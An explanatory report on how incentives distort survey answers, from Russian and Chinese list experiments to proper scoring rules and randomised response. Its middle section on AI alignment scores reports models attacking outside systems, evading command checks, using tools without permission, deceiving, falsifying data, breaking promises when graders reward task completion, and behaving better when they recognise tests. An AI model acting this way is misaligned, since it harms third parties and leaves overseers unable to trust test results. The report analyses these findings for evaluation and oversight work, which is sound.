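In January 2015 Frye and colleagues had the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, run list experiments on support for Vladimir Putin with about 1,600 people. A list experiment asks people how many names on a list they support, but not which ones. In one experiment, people shown three other living Russian politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, and people shown the same three plus Putin supported 1.92. The difference put Putin's support at 81 per cent, against 86 per cent when interviewers asked directly, a gap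 that could be due to chance.

The researchers also considered the worst case, in which everyone who reported supporting exactly one person on the longer list really supported nobody and was afraid to say so. Putin's support would then have been about 45 per cent. They found it implausible that most of these people were lying, since many Russians may have liked Putin and no other politician.

When they returned in 2020 and 2021, after Putin's popularity had fallen and the state had become more repressive, the gap had grown to between 9 and 23 points. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, could have concluded that many more Russians were now lying. But they had also run placebo experiments, with the same design but a name that people should have no reason to lie about, such as the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro or the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.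 This table compares those results with the ones for Putin from a list of past Soviet and Russian leaders:

| Survey | Name added to the list | Direct question (%) | List experiment (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Putin | 88 | 79 | 9 |
| March 2015 | Castro | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69 | 48 | 21 |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61 | 39 | 22 |
| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30 | 18 | 12 |
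| June 2022 | Putin | 84 | 63 | 21 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54 | 40 | 14 |

Few Russians can have been afraid to criticise Castro. Frye and colleagues attribute the placebo gaps to artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount when a list is longer. One possible cause is that a prominent name makes the others look less appealing by contrast. Replacing the other politicians with statements, such as "I usually read more than one newspaper or journal in a week", did not help. With those lists, the gaps in 2022 were 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

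If deflation lowers the estimate for every name equally, subtracting the placebo gap from Putin's gap leaves the part due to lying. For June 2021, that part is about zero with Brezhnev as the placebo and 9 points with Pavel Grudinin, the runner-up in the 2018 presidential election. For June 2022, it is 7 points with the lists of names and slightly below zero with the statements. Given the margins of error, none of these figures is clearly different from zero.

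IStories (2024), a Russian investigative outlet, disputes this reading. It questions whether Grudinin was a neutral choice, because some people may have been afraid to admit supporting him, and objects that the researchers do not explain why deflation grew so much after 2015. The second objection is harder to answer. Frye and colleagues mention that interviewers had switched from paper to tablets, but do not know why that would matter. Careless answers are not enough to explain the growth either, because picking numbers at random should move estimates towards 50 per cent, and Grudinin's fell from 30 to 18. *Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2022), however, found that a similar list inflated Putin's support in online surveys.

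Frye and colleagues conclude, cautiously, that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested. Their best evidence is the result for Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader arrested in January 2021. In February his support was 20 per cent when interviewers asked directly and 21 or 15 per cent in the list experiments. If fear caused the gaps for the other politicians, Russians were frank about a jailed dissident but hid their opinions of Castro and Brezhnev, which is hard to believe. If the list experiments deflated support, Navalny's estimates would be too low, and more people would have supported him than admitted it. But deflation may differ from one politician to another, in which case these experiments cannot measure anyone's popularity.

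### Political trust in China

List experiments in China have usually found that people overstate their trust in government, but by very different amounts. For *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 people online in 2018. Asked directly, 90.4 per cent said they trusted the central government, compared with 76.7 per cent in the list experiment. For local government the figures were 72.3 and 67 per cent. The gap was larger for the recent removal of the limit on presidential terms. Among people who took a side when asked directly, 59.6 per cent said they supported it, compared with 37 per cent in the list experiment.

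The margins of error are again wide. Trust in the central government could be anywhere from 56 to 97 per cent, a range that includes the direct figure. The evidence of overstatement is stronger for the term limit. Earlier studies that Nicholson and Huang cite found gaps of 4 points in a face-to-face national survey and of 25 and 28 points in online ones. Differences in samples and dates may explain part of that spread.

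Respondents who said they were highly satisfied with their lives overstated their trust in both levels of government. Nicholson and Huang had expected this, because comfortable people have more to lose. But life satisfaction was also self-reported, so some of these people may have been giving the safe answer to both questions. If so, fear could inflate the region's satisfaction score even though the question does not mention the government.

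*The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) makes a much larger comparison, using two face-to-face surveys in the same 74 Chinese prefectures. In a list experiment with 12,156 people in 2015, only 23.4 per cent trusted county or district officials. A direct question in a separate survey a year earlier gave 37.8 per cent, but it used a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted six or more as trust. Some of the gap may therefore come from the wording. Some would also come from the list format if lists deflate trust in China as they deflated Castro's popularity in Russia.

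More troubling, the amount of misreporting seems to differ between groups. When asked directly, people with health insurance or a pension more often said they trusted local officials, which suggested that expanding these programmes had won the officials support. In the list experiment, that relationship disappeared. If everyone overstated their trust by ten points, a government could still compare people with and without a pension, but when some groups overstate more than others, an ineffective programme can look like a success.

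Refusals to answer also distort the score. Earlier studies, as summarized by Li and colleagues, suggest that better-educated and richer people tend to answer sensitive questions falsely, while poorer and less educated people tend not to answer them at all. If the region drops the refusals, its score will mostly reflect the people who did answer, and they may have answered falsely.

### Whether happiness should be a target

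The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer have long used satisfaction surveys in their research but oppose making the results a policy target. Their paper *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2008) rejects the idea that governments should try to maximise total happiness through direct intervention. In *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (2013), Frey and Jana Gallus argue that once a national happiness index becomes a policy goal, "it can no longer be trusted to reflect people's true happiness". Citizens then have a reason to answer strategically, and the government has a reason to manipulate the index.

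The argument about governments is convincing, given what officials in Colombia and China have done with other numbers. The argument about citizens has less evidence. A single answer hardly affects a national average, and a vague goal of raising happiness gives nobody an obvious reason to lie. A takeover at 60 does give residents a reason, because they know what will happen and a campaign can tell them which answer to give. Frey and Gallus's claim is too broad for national happiness statistics in general, but it fits the region's trigger well.

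Stutzer also raises an objection that would hold even if everybody answered honestly. People care about how a government makes decisions as well as about the results, and economists call the value people place on the process "procedural utility". A government that acts directly on a satisfaction score has asked residents how they feel without giving them a say in the decision.

Stutzer would still use the surveys to diagnose social problems, compare institutions and inform democratic debate. The surveys are worth keeping because hospital records and tax returns do not show whether people are lonely or feel that their lives are going badly. A government that stopped asking would have to guess. If 30 per cent of people are satisfied in one district and 60 per cent in another, officials have a reason to find out why. Residents would have less reason to lie if no takeover depended on their answers,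 and researchers have devised payments and privacy methods that make honesty more attractive. But people may still be afraid to answer honestly when a survey triggers no decision. The Chinese surveys triggered none, yet a simple comparison of the direct answers would have suggested that pensions increased trust, an effect the list experiment did not find.

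## How AI alignment scores are distorted

An alignment score summarises how often an AI model behaves as intended across a set of tests. The developer writes scenarios in which the model could misbehave and runs the model through them many times. A grader, often another AI model, marks each run, and the developer calculates the failure rate. The model may behave well only when it recognises a test, which gives the developer a problem like the pollster's. Like the regional government, the developer also has its own reasons to want a good result.

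### From test scenarios to a release decision

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a system card, a developer's public account of a model's tests and safeguards. The alignment results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mostly compare Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Four of them are failure rates on tests designed to tempt the model:

| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
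|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked command | Retrying or evading a refusal by a second model that checks commands | 5 | 0 |
| Warnings | Looking for a way round an access error or content restriction | 64 | 19 |
| Planted shortcut | Attacking a system outside the assigned task | 55.4 | 0 |
| Office tasks | Unauthorised purchases, leaked data and similar outcomes | 18.8 | 3.4 |

For the planted-shortcut test, OpenAI took the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and hid a second copy of the answer on a system the model was not allowed to attack. Sol attacked that system in more than half of its runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 per cent of runs.

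A plain average of the four tests would give Sol an alignment score of 64 out of 100 and Astra 94. In that average, attacking the wrong system would count no more than ignoring an access error. Most of Astra's lost points would come from the warnings test, which OpenAI describes as mainly about low-stakes situations.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, using an AI model to imitate the software tools' responses. A monitoring model read each run, including the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), and rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It rated 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's at 3 or higher. A 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. By this measure, Astra misbehaves about half as often as Sol, compared with about a sixth as often in the average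 of the four tests. The replay is probably the better guide to everyday work, because its tasks were not designed to tempt the models into misbehaving.

OpenAI stated its overall verdict in words, saying that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". Anthropic also used words in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, where it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Verdicts like these have no published weights for individual results, so outsiders cannot tell how bad one result would have to be to outweigh the others.

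### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, adds that it had used outside tools and services without permission.

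The decision was costly. OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day, and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a publicity stunt, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The case is therefore good evidence that poor alignment results can stop a release that a company expected to profit from. It is weaker evidence of how often they do, because a model with misleadingly good scores would have gone on sale without attracting this kind of attention.

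Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that no company should be making it. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to stop its models from attacking outside organisations, and had been slow to tell the Australian government that its agents had accessed medical data. Every developer gains from having the best model on the market, and competitors may be less careful. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. The argument holds even if OpenAI judged well, because a company that makes the product, writes the tests, sets the pass mark and announces the result can do all of this correctly and still leave outsiders unable to verify it.

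OpenAI plans to build later versions on the same base model while it works on the model's failings. Developers should try to fix a model that fails an alignment test, but this also means adjusting the model until it passes, which may improve its conduct or only its test results.

### Choosing the version and the tests

A developer can test several saved versions of a model from training before choosing one. Suppose ten versions all misbehave in 10 per cent of situations, and the developer tests each on 200 scenarios. By chance, the measured rates will vary with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. The lowest of the ten rates will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations below the true rate, at 6.7 per cent. If the rule is to release a model that fails 8 per cent of scenarios or fewer, there is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one version will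 pass, even though the true rate for all ten is above the limit.

The same selection error makes a school's top exam scorers less able than their marks suggest, and it can happen without cheating. On a fresh set of scenarios, the winner's score would return to about 10 per cent. Using more scenarios from the start also helps, but only if they really differ. One Anthropic suite consisted of many variants of three stories, and a thousand such variants may reveal little more than a few dozen.

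Luck also matters when the pass mark is the previous model's score. If a developer chose the old model partly because it tested well, luck probably raised its score, and an equally good successor will tend to score lower. Nothing in the public accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that this happened, but a company that compares each model with the last should retest both.

The choice of scenarios can favour the new model instead. OpenAI built several of its safety benchmarks from cases that its existing models had handled badly. Suppose two equally good models each fail 10 per cent of 1,000 scenarios at random. If a developer keeps only the 100 that the old model failed, the new one will fail about ten of them, and the developer may report a tenfold improvement. Real failures are not purely random, so the true bias is smaller. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its tests of jailbreaks,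 prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules. It expected older models to do worse because the prompts had been designed to defeat those models. The replayed staff tasks avoid this bias because OpenAI did not pick them based on Sol's failures.

### Selective reporting

A developer can also mislead people by choosing which accurate results to publish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's open-source software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4 per cent). OpenAI's card reports both rates, but a company could have published either one alone without saying anything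 false.

The card includes other unflattering results. Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol did, and its chain of thought gave monitors less evidence of misbehaviour. But TNW (2026) noted that the figures at launch came from OpenAI, that nobody had independently reproduced them, and that OpenAI compared Astra with its own earlier model instead of the latest from Anthropic or Google. Anthropic did compare Claude Mythos 5 with other developers' models and reported that it behaved better, but a company has an advantage when it chooses the tests.

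Leaving out a result can be honest. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic explaining why it withheld the full results of one suite for Claude Haiku 4.5. The scenarios were meant to elicit blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes, and Haiku often wrote in its reasoning that they looked like tests. Anthropic said it did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real emergency. Publishing a low rate of blackmail would have made the company look good, so it probably gave up good publicity by withholding the results. A developer could use the same reasoning to justify dropping a bad result, by arguing that the model had recognized that the victim was not real. Deciding before the test how much recognition would invalidate it can prevent that suspicion.

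### Training on material like the tests

A model can do well on a test because its training included the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure facts online, leak into academic papers, blog posts and software forums, where a model can also come across them while searching. In some cases, Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

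Alignment tests rarely have an answer key, but a model can learn what the scenarios look like. If training includes hundreds of stories in which an assistant finds a password and should leave it alone, the model will probably pass a test with another such story, but it may still misuse an unlocked account. To avoid this, OpenAI wrote two of its tests, on blocked commands and warnings, after Astra had finished training. It wrote the planted-shortcut test after a security incident involving earlier models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and says it built no training exercises to imitate it. Training did penalise cheating on other tasks, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the effect would carry over to this test.

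Training on test-like material is not always gaming, because the improvement can carry over well beyond that material. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas covered in training, and the gains persisted when testers tried to undo them.

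A model that has learned to behave well whenever somebody is grading it would improve its scores on all the alignment benchmarks, even if there were dozens of them.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. Researchers measure it by reading the model's written reasoning or by examining its internal activity. The second method matters because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In 2026, researchers using each method found more awareness in newer models.

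OpenAI found stated awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of staff tasks replayed with Astra and 2.8 per cent of those replayed with Sol, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it much more often in its own scenarios. Mentions of being tested appeared in 41.1 per cent of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives a figure of between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models.

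These percentages come from different scenarios and methods, so they do not show which company's models are most aware. They also do not show how much awareness changes a score. Suppose a model recognises a share *p* of its tests, misbehaves at rate *a* when it does and at rate *u* when it does not. The measured rate is then:

measured rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *u*

In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so *a* is zero and *u* is the measured rate divided by 1 − *p*. For Astra's replayed tasks, that would raise the rate of serious flags from 0.063 to 0.070 per cent, still about half of Sol's 0.135. If *p* were 0.5, as in Apollo's scenarios, the true rate could be double the measured one. OpenAI made a similar check by dropping every task in which either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. Neither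 calculation can correct for awareness that a model does not state. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A more direct way to find the effect is to change what the model is told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs normally and in 7 per cent when the instructions mentioned that the task measured behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The model was also told about the test, which is different from noticing it unprompted. Still, a 27-point drop is large enough that a developer would want to look for the same effect in its own tests.

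A model that suspects it is being tested can also score worse than it should. In AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it may have attacked because it thought nobody would be harmed. AISI accepted that this would weaken the evidence. But Jackson reports that Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, said Astra had also attacked targets it had described as real. Models from other companies had attacked real systems after wrongly calling them simulated, so a model's belief that it is in a test is a weak safeguard.

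A model's awareness of being tested can raise or lower its score, so reporting how often it is aware does not tell readers how to correct the score. This is cheema's complaint about Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, which gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. Apollo was more cautious, concluding that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra was so often aware of being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it. In one simulated research task, for example, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100.

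### Models that side with their grader

Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically and get the same alignment score.

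To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made the grader and the developer disagree. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership another. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the instructions because a capable model might have recognised a test.

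If *R*₁ is how often the first copy uses a style that its grader prefers, and *R*₂ is how often the second copy uses the same style when leadership prefers it, the measure is:

gap = ln[*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂)]

A positive gap means the model's output favors the grader's preference. The logarithms keep the measure useful when a style is already so common or so rare that its rate can change little.

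Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please graders, users or leadership. It usually identified the right party, though the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. Results for conflicts between the other parties, which included a fictional EU law, changed little. The fictional law served as a control, as Castro's name did in the Russian surveys, and its results support the main finding.

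The researchers then repeated the test with honesty in place of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The late version of o3 broke its promise in 87 per cent of runs after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks and leadership wanted honesty, and in 9 per cent after learning the reverse. The early version broke it in 40 and 24 per cent of runs, respectively. On the logarithmic scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

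The late version broke its promise at close to this 87 per cent rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it behave honestly, and a model in an alignment test has good reason to expect such a grader.

In a separate comparison, Højmark and colleagues used models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was only 2 points in the original and 15 in the version trained to cheat.

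The versions of o3 had no safety training, so these figures do not describe a product that anyone could use. The increase was weaker and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and the researchers do not know why. Fictional documents might favour one party in a way nobody noticed. But the researchers checked several other explanations, such as later versions being better at learning from the documents, and found none that accounted for the increase.

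*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each successful use of a strategy makes it 10 per cent more likely, and a trick that suits one kind of task starts out 1,000 times as common as working out what the grader wants. After 100 rounds on that one kind of task, both have grown equally, so the trick is still 1,000 times as common. If the 100 rounds are instead spread evenly over 50 kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick succeeds only twice. Working out what the grader wants succeeds every time and ends up about 11 times as common as any trick.

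The toy model in *Physics of RL* behaved similarly. With enough variety in training, reward-seeking came to dominate no matter how rare it was at the start. Real training is far more complicated, and the o3 study does not test the hypothesis because it did not vary the diversity of tasks.

If the hypothesis is right, the results of Jagadeesh and colleagues are harder to interpret. Varied training is the usual way to make good behaviour carry over to new situations, but it would also favour a model that looks for a grader in each situation, and benchmark scores would rise in either case.

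### Whether models falsify preferences

A model that keeps its promises when it expects a grader to reward honesty resembles a resident who praises the governor when an official is listening. In both cases, the behaviour would change if the pressure did. But a model can falsify a preference, in Kuran's sense, only if it has a private preference to hide. The teacher who tells an interviewer that she is satisfied has one, since she was dissatisfied before the interview and will remain so afterwards.

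The o3 study found nothing equivalent. The late version broke its promises after one set of documents and kept them after the other, and neither result is better evidence of what the model privately prefers. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on some kinds of task but not others, and say that the approval such a model pursues is undefined when no grader is present. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes models that routinely cut corners to score well, but calls this misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent".

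A model that sought a grader's approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding retraining, would be a closer match. The o3 study cannot distinguish this from seeking approval for its own sake. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to find the same hidden aim in many settings, including ones where the model expected no grader. Anthropic has found internal signs that Mythos 5 recognises some of its destructive actions as transgressions while it carries them out, but a model can recognise that an action breaks a rule without having a settled preference about it.

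Asking a frightened resident in private can bring out an opinion they already hold. If a model has no settled preference, though, a disguised test that it doesn't recognise shows only how it behaves in that setting, and it may behave differently in another. The developer then needs to test it in many settings, as close as possible to the ones where people will use it.

### Outside checks

Outside testers can reduce selective reporting, but developers usually control their access. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for three days, and on one of them it could not see the model's chain of thought. METR, a research organisation that assesses AI capabilities, examined how far Claude Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research. METR (2026) says it worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary itself, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. This disclosure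 is useful, but readers still cannot see what the editing changed.

State laws are beginning to add duties for AI developers. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. In 2028, Illinois will also become the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

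A published framework gives outsiders a rule to compare with a company's decisions. An auditor with access to internal records could count the versions a developer tested and identify the results it left out. Evaluation awareness would be harder to find this way, because a model that recognises a test and behaves well in it leaves an accurate record of good behaviour. In July 2026, Apollo Research called for outside organisations to assess training runs as well as finished models. An assessor who could test versions from several stages of training, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, might see a model starting to favour what its grader rewards while its alignment scores only improved.

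## Ways of asking that reward honest answers

When people lie to get a decision that benefits them, a survey designer can try to change what they gain by lying. In mechanism design, economists look for rules under which even a selfish person does best by telling the truth. Some of these rules change only how the answers are combined.

### Means, medians and exaggeration

Suppose the takeover rule applied to satisfaction alone, and the region's five districts reported scores of 40, 50, 55, 60 and 70. The mean is 55. If the last district reports 100 instead of 70, the mean rises to 61 and crosses the threshold of 60. The median, the middle score when the scores are ranked, stays at 55 because raising a score that is already above the median doesn't change it.

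The median discourages exaggeration best when each reporter has a preferred result and likes other results less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Suppose the five numbers are how many millions each district wants to spend on a shared hospital, and the median sets the budget. The district that wants 70 would like more than 55, but no report above 55 changes the median. If it reported 45, the median would drop to 50, which is further from what it wants. Likewise, the districts that want less than 55 could only raise the median by changing their reports, and the one that wants 55 already has it, so no district can gain by lying.

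With the mean, nearly every district can gain by misreporting. If reports have to lie between 0 and 100, the two districts that want less than 55 will end up reporting 0 and the two that want more will report 100. The middle district then has to report 75 to bring the mean back to 55. The hospital gets the same money as under the median, but a district that wanted 60 and one that wanted 70 would both report 100, so readers couldn't tell them apart.

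Satisfaction scores fit this argument badly, because they are meant to be facts. A district that opposes a takeover wants the overall figure to reach 60, whatever its own figure is. Under the median, the district at 55 can achieve this alone by reporting 60, whereas under the mean the districts would have to add 25 points between them. The median protects against one wild report but gives a lot of power to the district in the middle. It also ignores how bad things are at the bottom, since the district at 40 could fall to 10 without changing the result.

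### When a false vote pays

Without a restriction like single-peaked preferences, almost every voting rule can reward a voter for lying. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved this in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite did so independently in 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers any rule that takes each voter's ranking of the possible outcomes and picks one winner without using chance. If at least three outcomes can win and voters may rank them in any order, then either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

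For example, suppose nine councillors each vote for a takeover, the current government or a fresh election, and the takeover wins ties. Four vote for the takeover and four for the current government. The ninth likes the fresh election best and the takeover least. An honest vote would leave a tie, which the takeover wins, but a vote for the current government would defeat the takeover. Another rule, such as giving points for second place, would change which lies help, but by the theorem some voter could still benefit from lying in some situation. The theorem does not establish how often this happens. In a large electorate a single ballot rarely matters, and a voter needs a good idea of how the others will vote before a lie is worth trying.

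The theorem doesn't apply to a majority vote between two outcomes because it requires at least three. A resident who opposes a takeover can lie only by voting for it. If the other voters are evenly split, that lie brings about the result she dislikes, and otherwise it changes nothing, so voting honestly never leaves her worse off. But the official who chooses the two options may decide the result before anyone votes by leaving the fresh election off the ballot.

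The hospital median avoids the problem in a different way, because it relies on voters not holding every possible ranking. If the district that wants 70 thinks a half-built hospital is worse than a small clinic, it may prefer spending 50 to spending 55. It could then gain by falsely reporting 45, which would pull the median down to 50.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

If somebody can check a fact later, the central government can pay people for accuracy, but some payment formulas reward overstating certainty. Suppose an official has to state the probability *y* that a hospital will open by December. An obvious rule pays *y* units if it opens and 1 − *y* if it doesn't. An official who puts the chance at 70 per cent then expects 0.7*y* + 0.3(1 − *y*) = 0.3 + 0.4*y*, which is highest when *y* is 1, so the official earns the most on average by claiming to be certain.

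A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a person's honest probability brings the highest expected payment. One of the best known is the quadratic rule, which pays 2*y* − *y*² if the event happens and 1 − *y*² if it doesn't. The same official now expects:

- 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 for reporting 70 per cent
- 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 for claiming to be certain
- 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.75 for reporting 50 per cent

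In general, someone who believes *p* and reports *y* loses (*y* − *p*)² on average compared with reporting *p*. Because the difference is squared, the penalty for a small lie is very small. Someone who believes 70 per cent and reports 80 loses only 0.01.

That is a problem if the official has another reason to sound optimistic. Suppose the government multiplies the payment by *S*, and each extra percentage point of optimism is worth *b*/100 to the official, perhaps because it attracts funding. The official does best by reporting *p* + *b*/(2*S*), up to a maximum of 1. With *S* at 100 and *b* at 40, an official who believes 70 per cent will say 90. Doubling the payment only halves the exaggeration.

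The rule also relies on people caring only about their average payment. A report of 50 per cent earns 0.75 whatever happens, so a cautious official may prefer it to an honest report whose payment depends on the outcome.

### The Bayesian truth serum

No later event will settle whether a woman was satisfied with her life. In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers anyway, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, describe its subject as "intrinsically private matters, such as opinions, tastes, and behavior". It pays for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

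1. Each respondent says whether she is satisfied and predicts what percentage of people will give each answer.
2. The researchers calculate the actual percentages and the average predictions, using a geometric mean. Suppose 60 per cent say they are dissatisfied, but the average prediction was 40.
3. Everyone who said "dissatisfied" earns ln(60/40) = 0.41. Everyone who said "satisfied", an answer that 40 per cent gave and people predicted at 60, earns ln(40/60) = −0.41.
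4. Each respondent also loses points if her prediction was wrong, which gives her a reason to predict carefully. Someone who predicted 40 and 60 loses 0.6 × ln(60/40) + 0.4 × ln(40/60) = 0.08.

A dissatisfied respondent with that prediction ends up with 0.32, and a satisfied one with −0.49.

This rewards honest answers because a respondent's own opinion is evidence of how common that opinion is. Suppose everyone knows there are two equally common kinds of district, one where 70 per cent of people are dissatisfied and one where 30 per cent are, but nobody knows which kind they live in. A dissatisfied woman reasons that there is a 70 per cent chance she is in the unhappy kind, so she expects 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 per cent to be dissatisfied. Her satisfied neighbour, by the same reasoning, expects 42 per cent. The average prediction will fall between the two, so the dissatisfied woman expects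 it to understate dissatisfaction. If everyone else is honest, she can expect about 0.07 for telling the truth in step 3 and −0.22 for lying.

The proof that honesty pays rests on several assumptions:

- Respondents start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be spread, and differ only because of their own opinions.
- Each treats her own opinion as evidence of what others think, and people with the same opinion draw the same conclusion from it.
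- The sample is large.
- Everyone else answers honestly.
- Respondents want the highest average score and have no other stake in their answers.

The first assumption fails for a newcomer who is unhappy but convinced that everyone else is content. She expects dissatisfaction to be rarer than others predict, so she may think she would do better by lying. A campaign that tells residents how to answer would undermine the fourth assumption, and a takeover rule violates the last.

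Baillon and Xu (2021) propose a simpler bet, which they call top-flop betting. A call centre that wants to know whether customers are satisfied asks each one to bet whether the employee they spoke to has a higher or lower satisfaction rate than another employee picked at random. Winners get a prize. Someone who had a good call has reason to bet on "higher", and customers don't need to understand logarithms. But when the bet depends on an existing rating, it is no more reliable than that rating. If a district's published satisfaction is inflated, residents who know this will win by betting on the inflated figure.

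### Hiding an answer behind a coin

Randomised response, which statisticians have used since the 1960s, makes honest answers safer without paying for them. An interviewer asks, "Are you dissatisfied with your life?" and the respondent tosses a coin where the interviewer cannot see it. If it lands heads, she says yes whatever the truth is. If tails, she answers truthfully. Nobody else can tell whether she said yes because she is dissatisfied or because the coin landed heads.

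The researchers can still work out the overall percentage who are dissatisfied. If a share *d* of people are dissatisfied, the share who say yes is 1/2 + *d*/2. In the invented region, 52 per cent are dissatisfied, so 76 per cent say yes. The researchers double that and subtract 100 to get 52.

The coin's noise makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 honest respondents, a direct question has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and the coin version has about 5. The coin version would need roughly 2,900 people to match the direct question's precision. It is still more precise than a list experiment. With 1,600 people, the list experiment in the earlier example had a margin of 9 points, and the coin version would have about 4.

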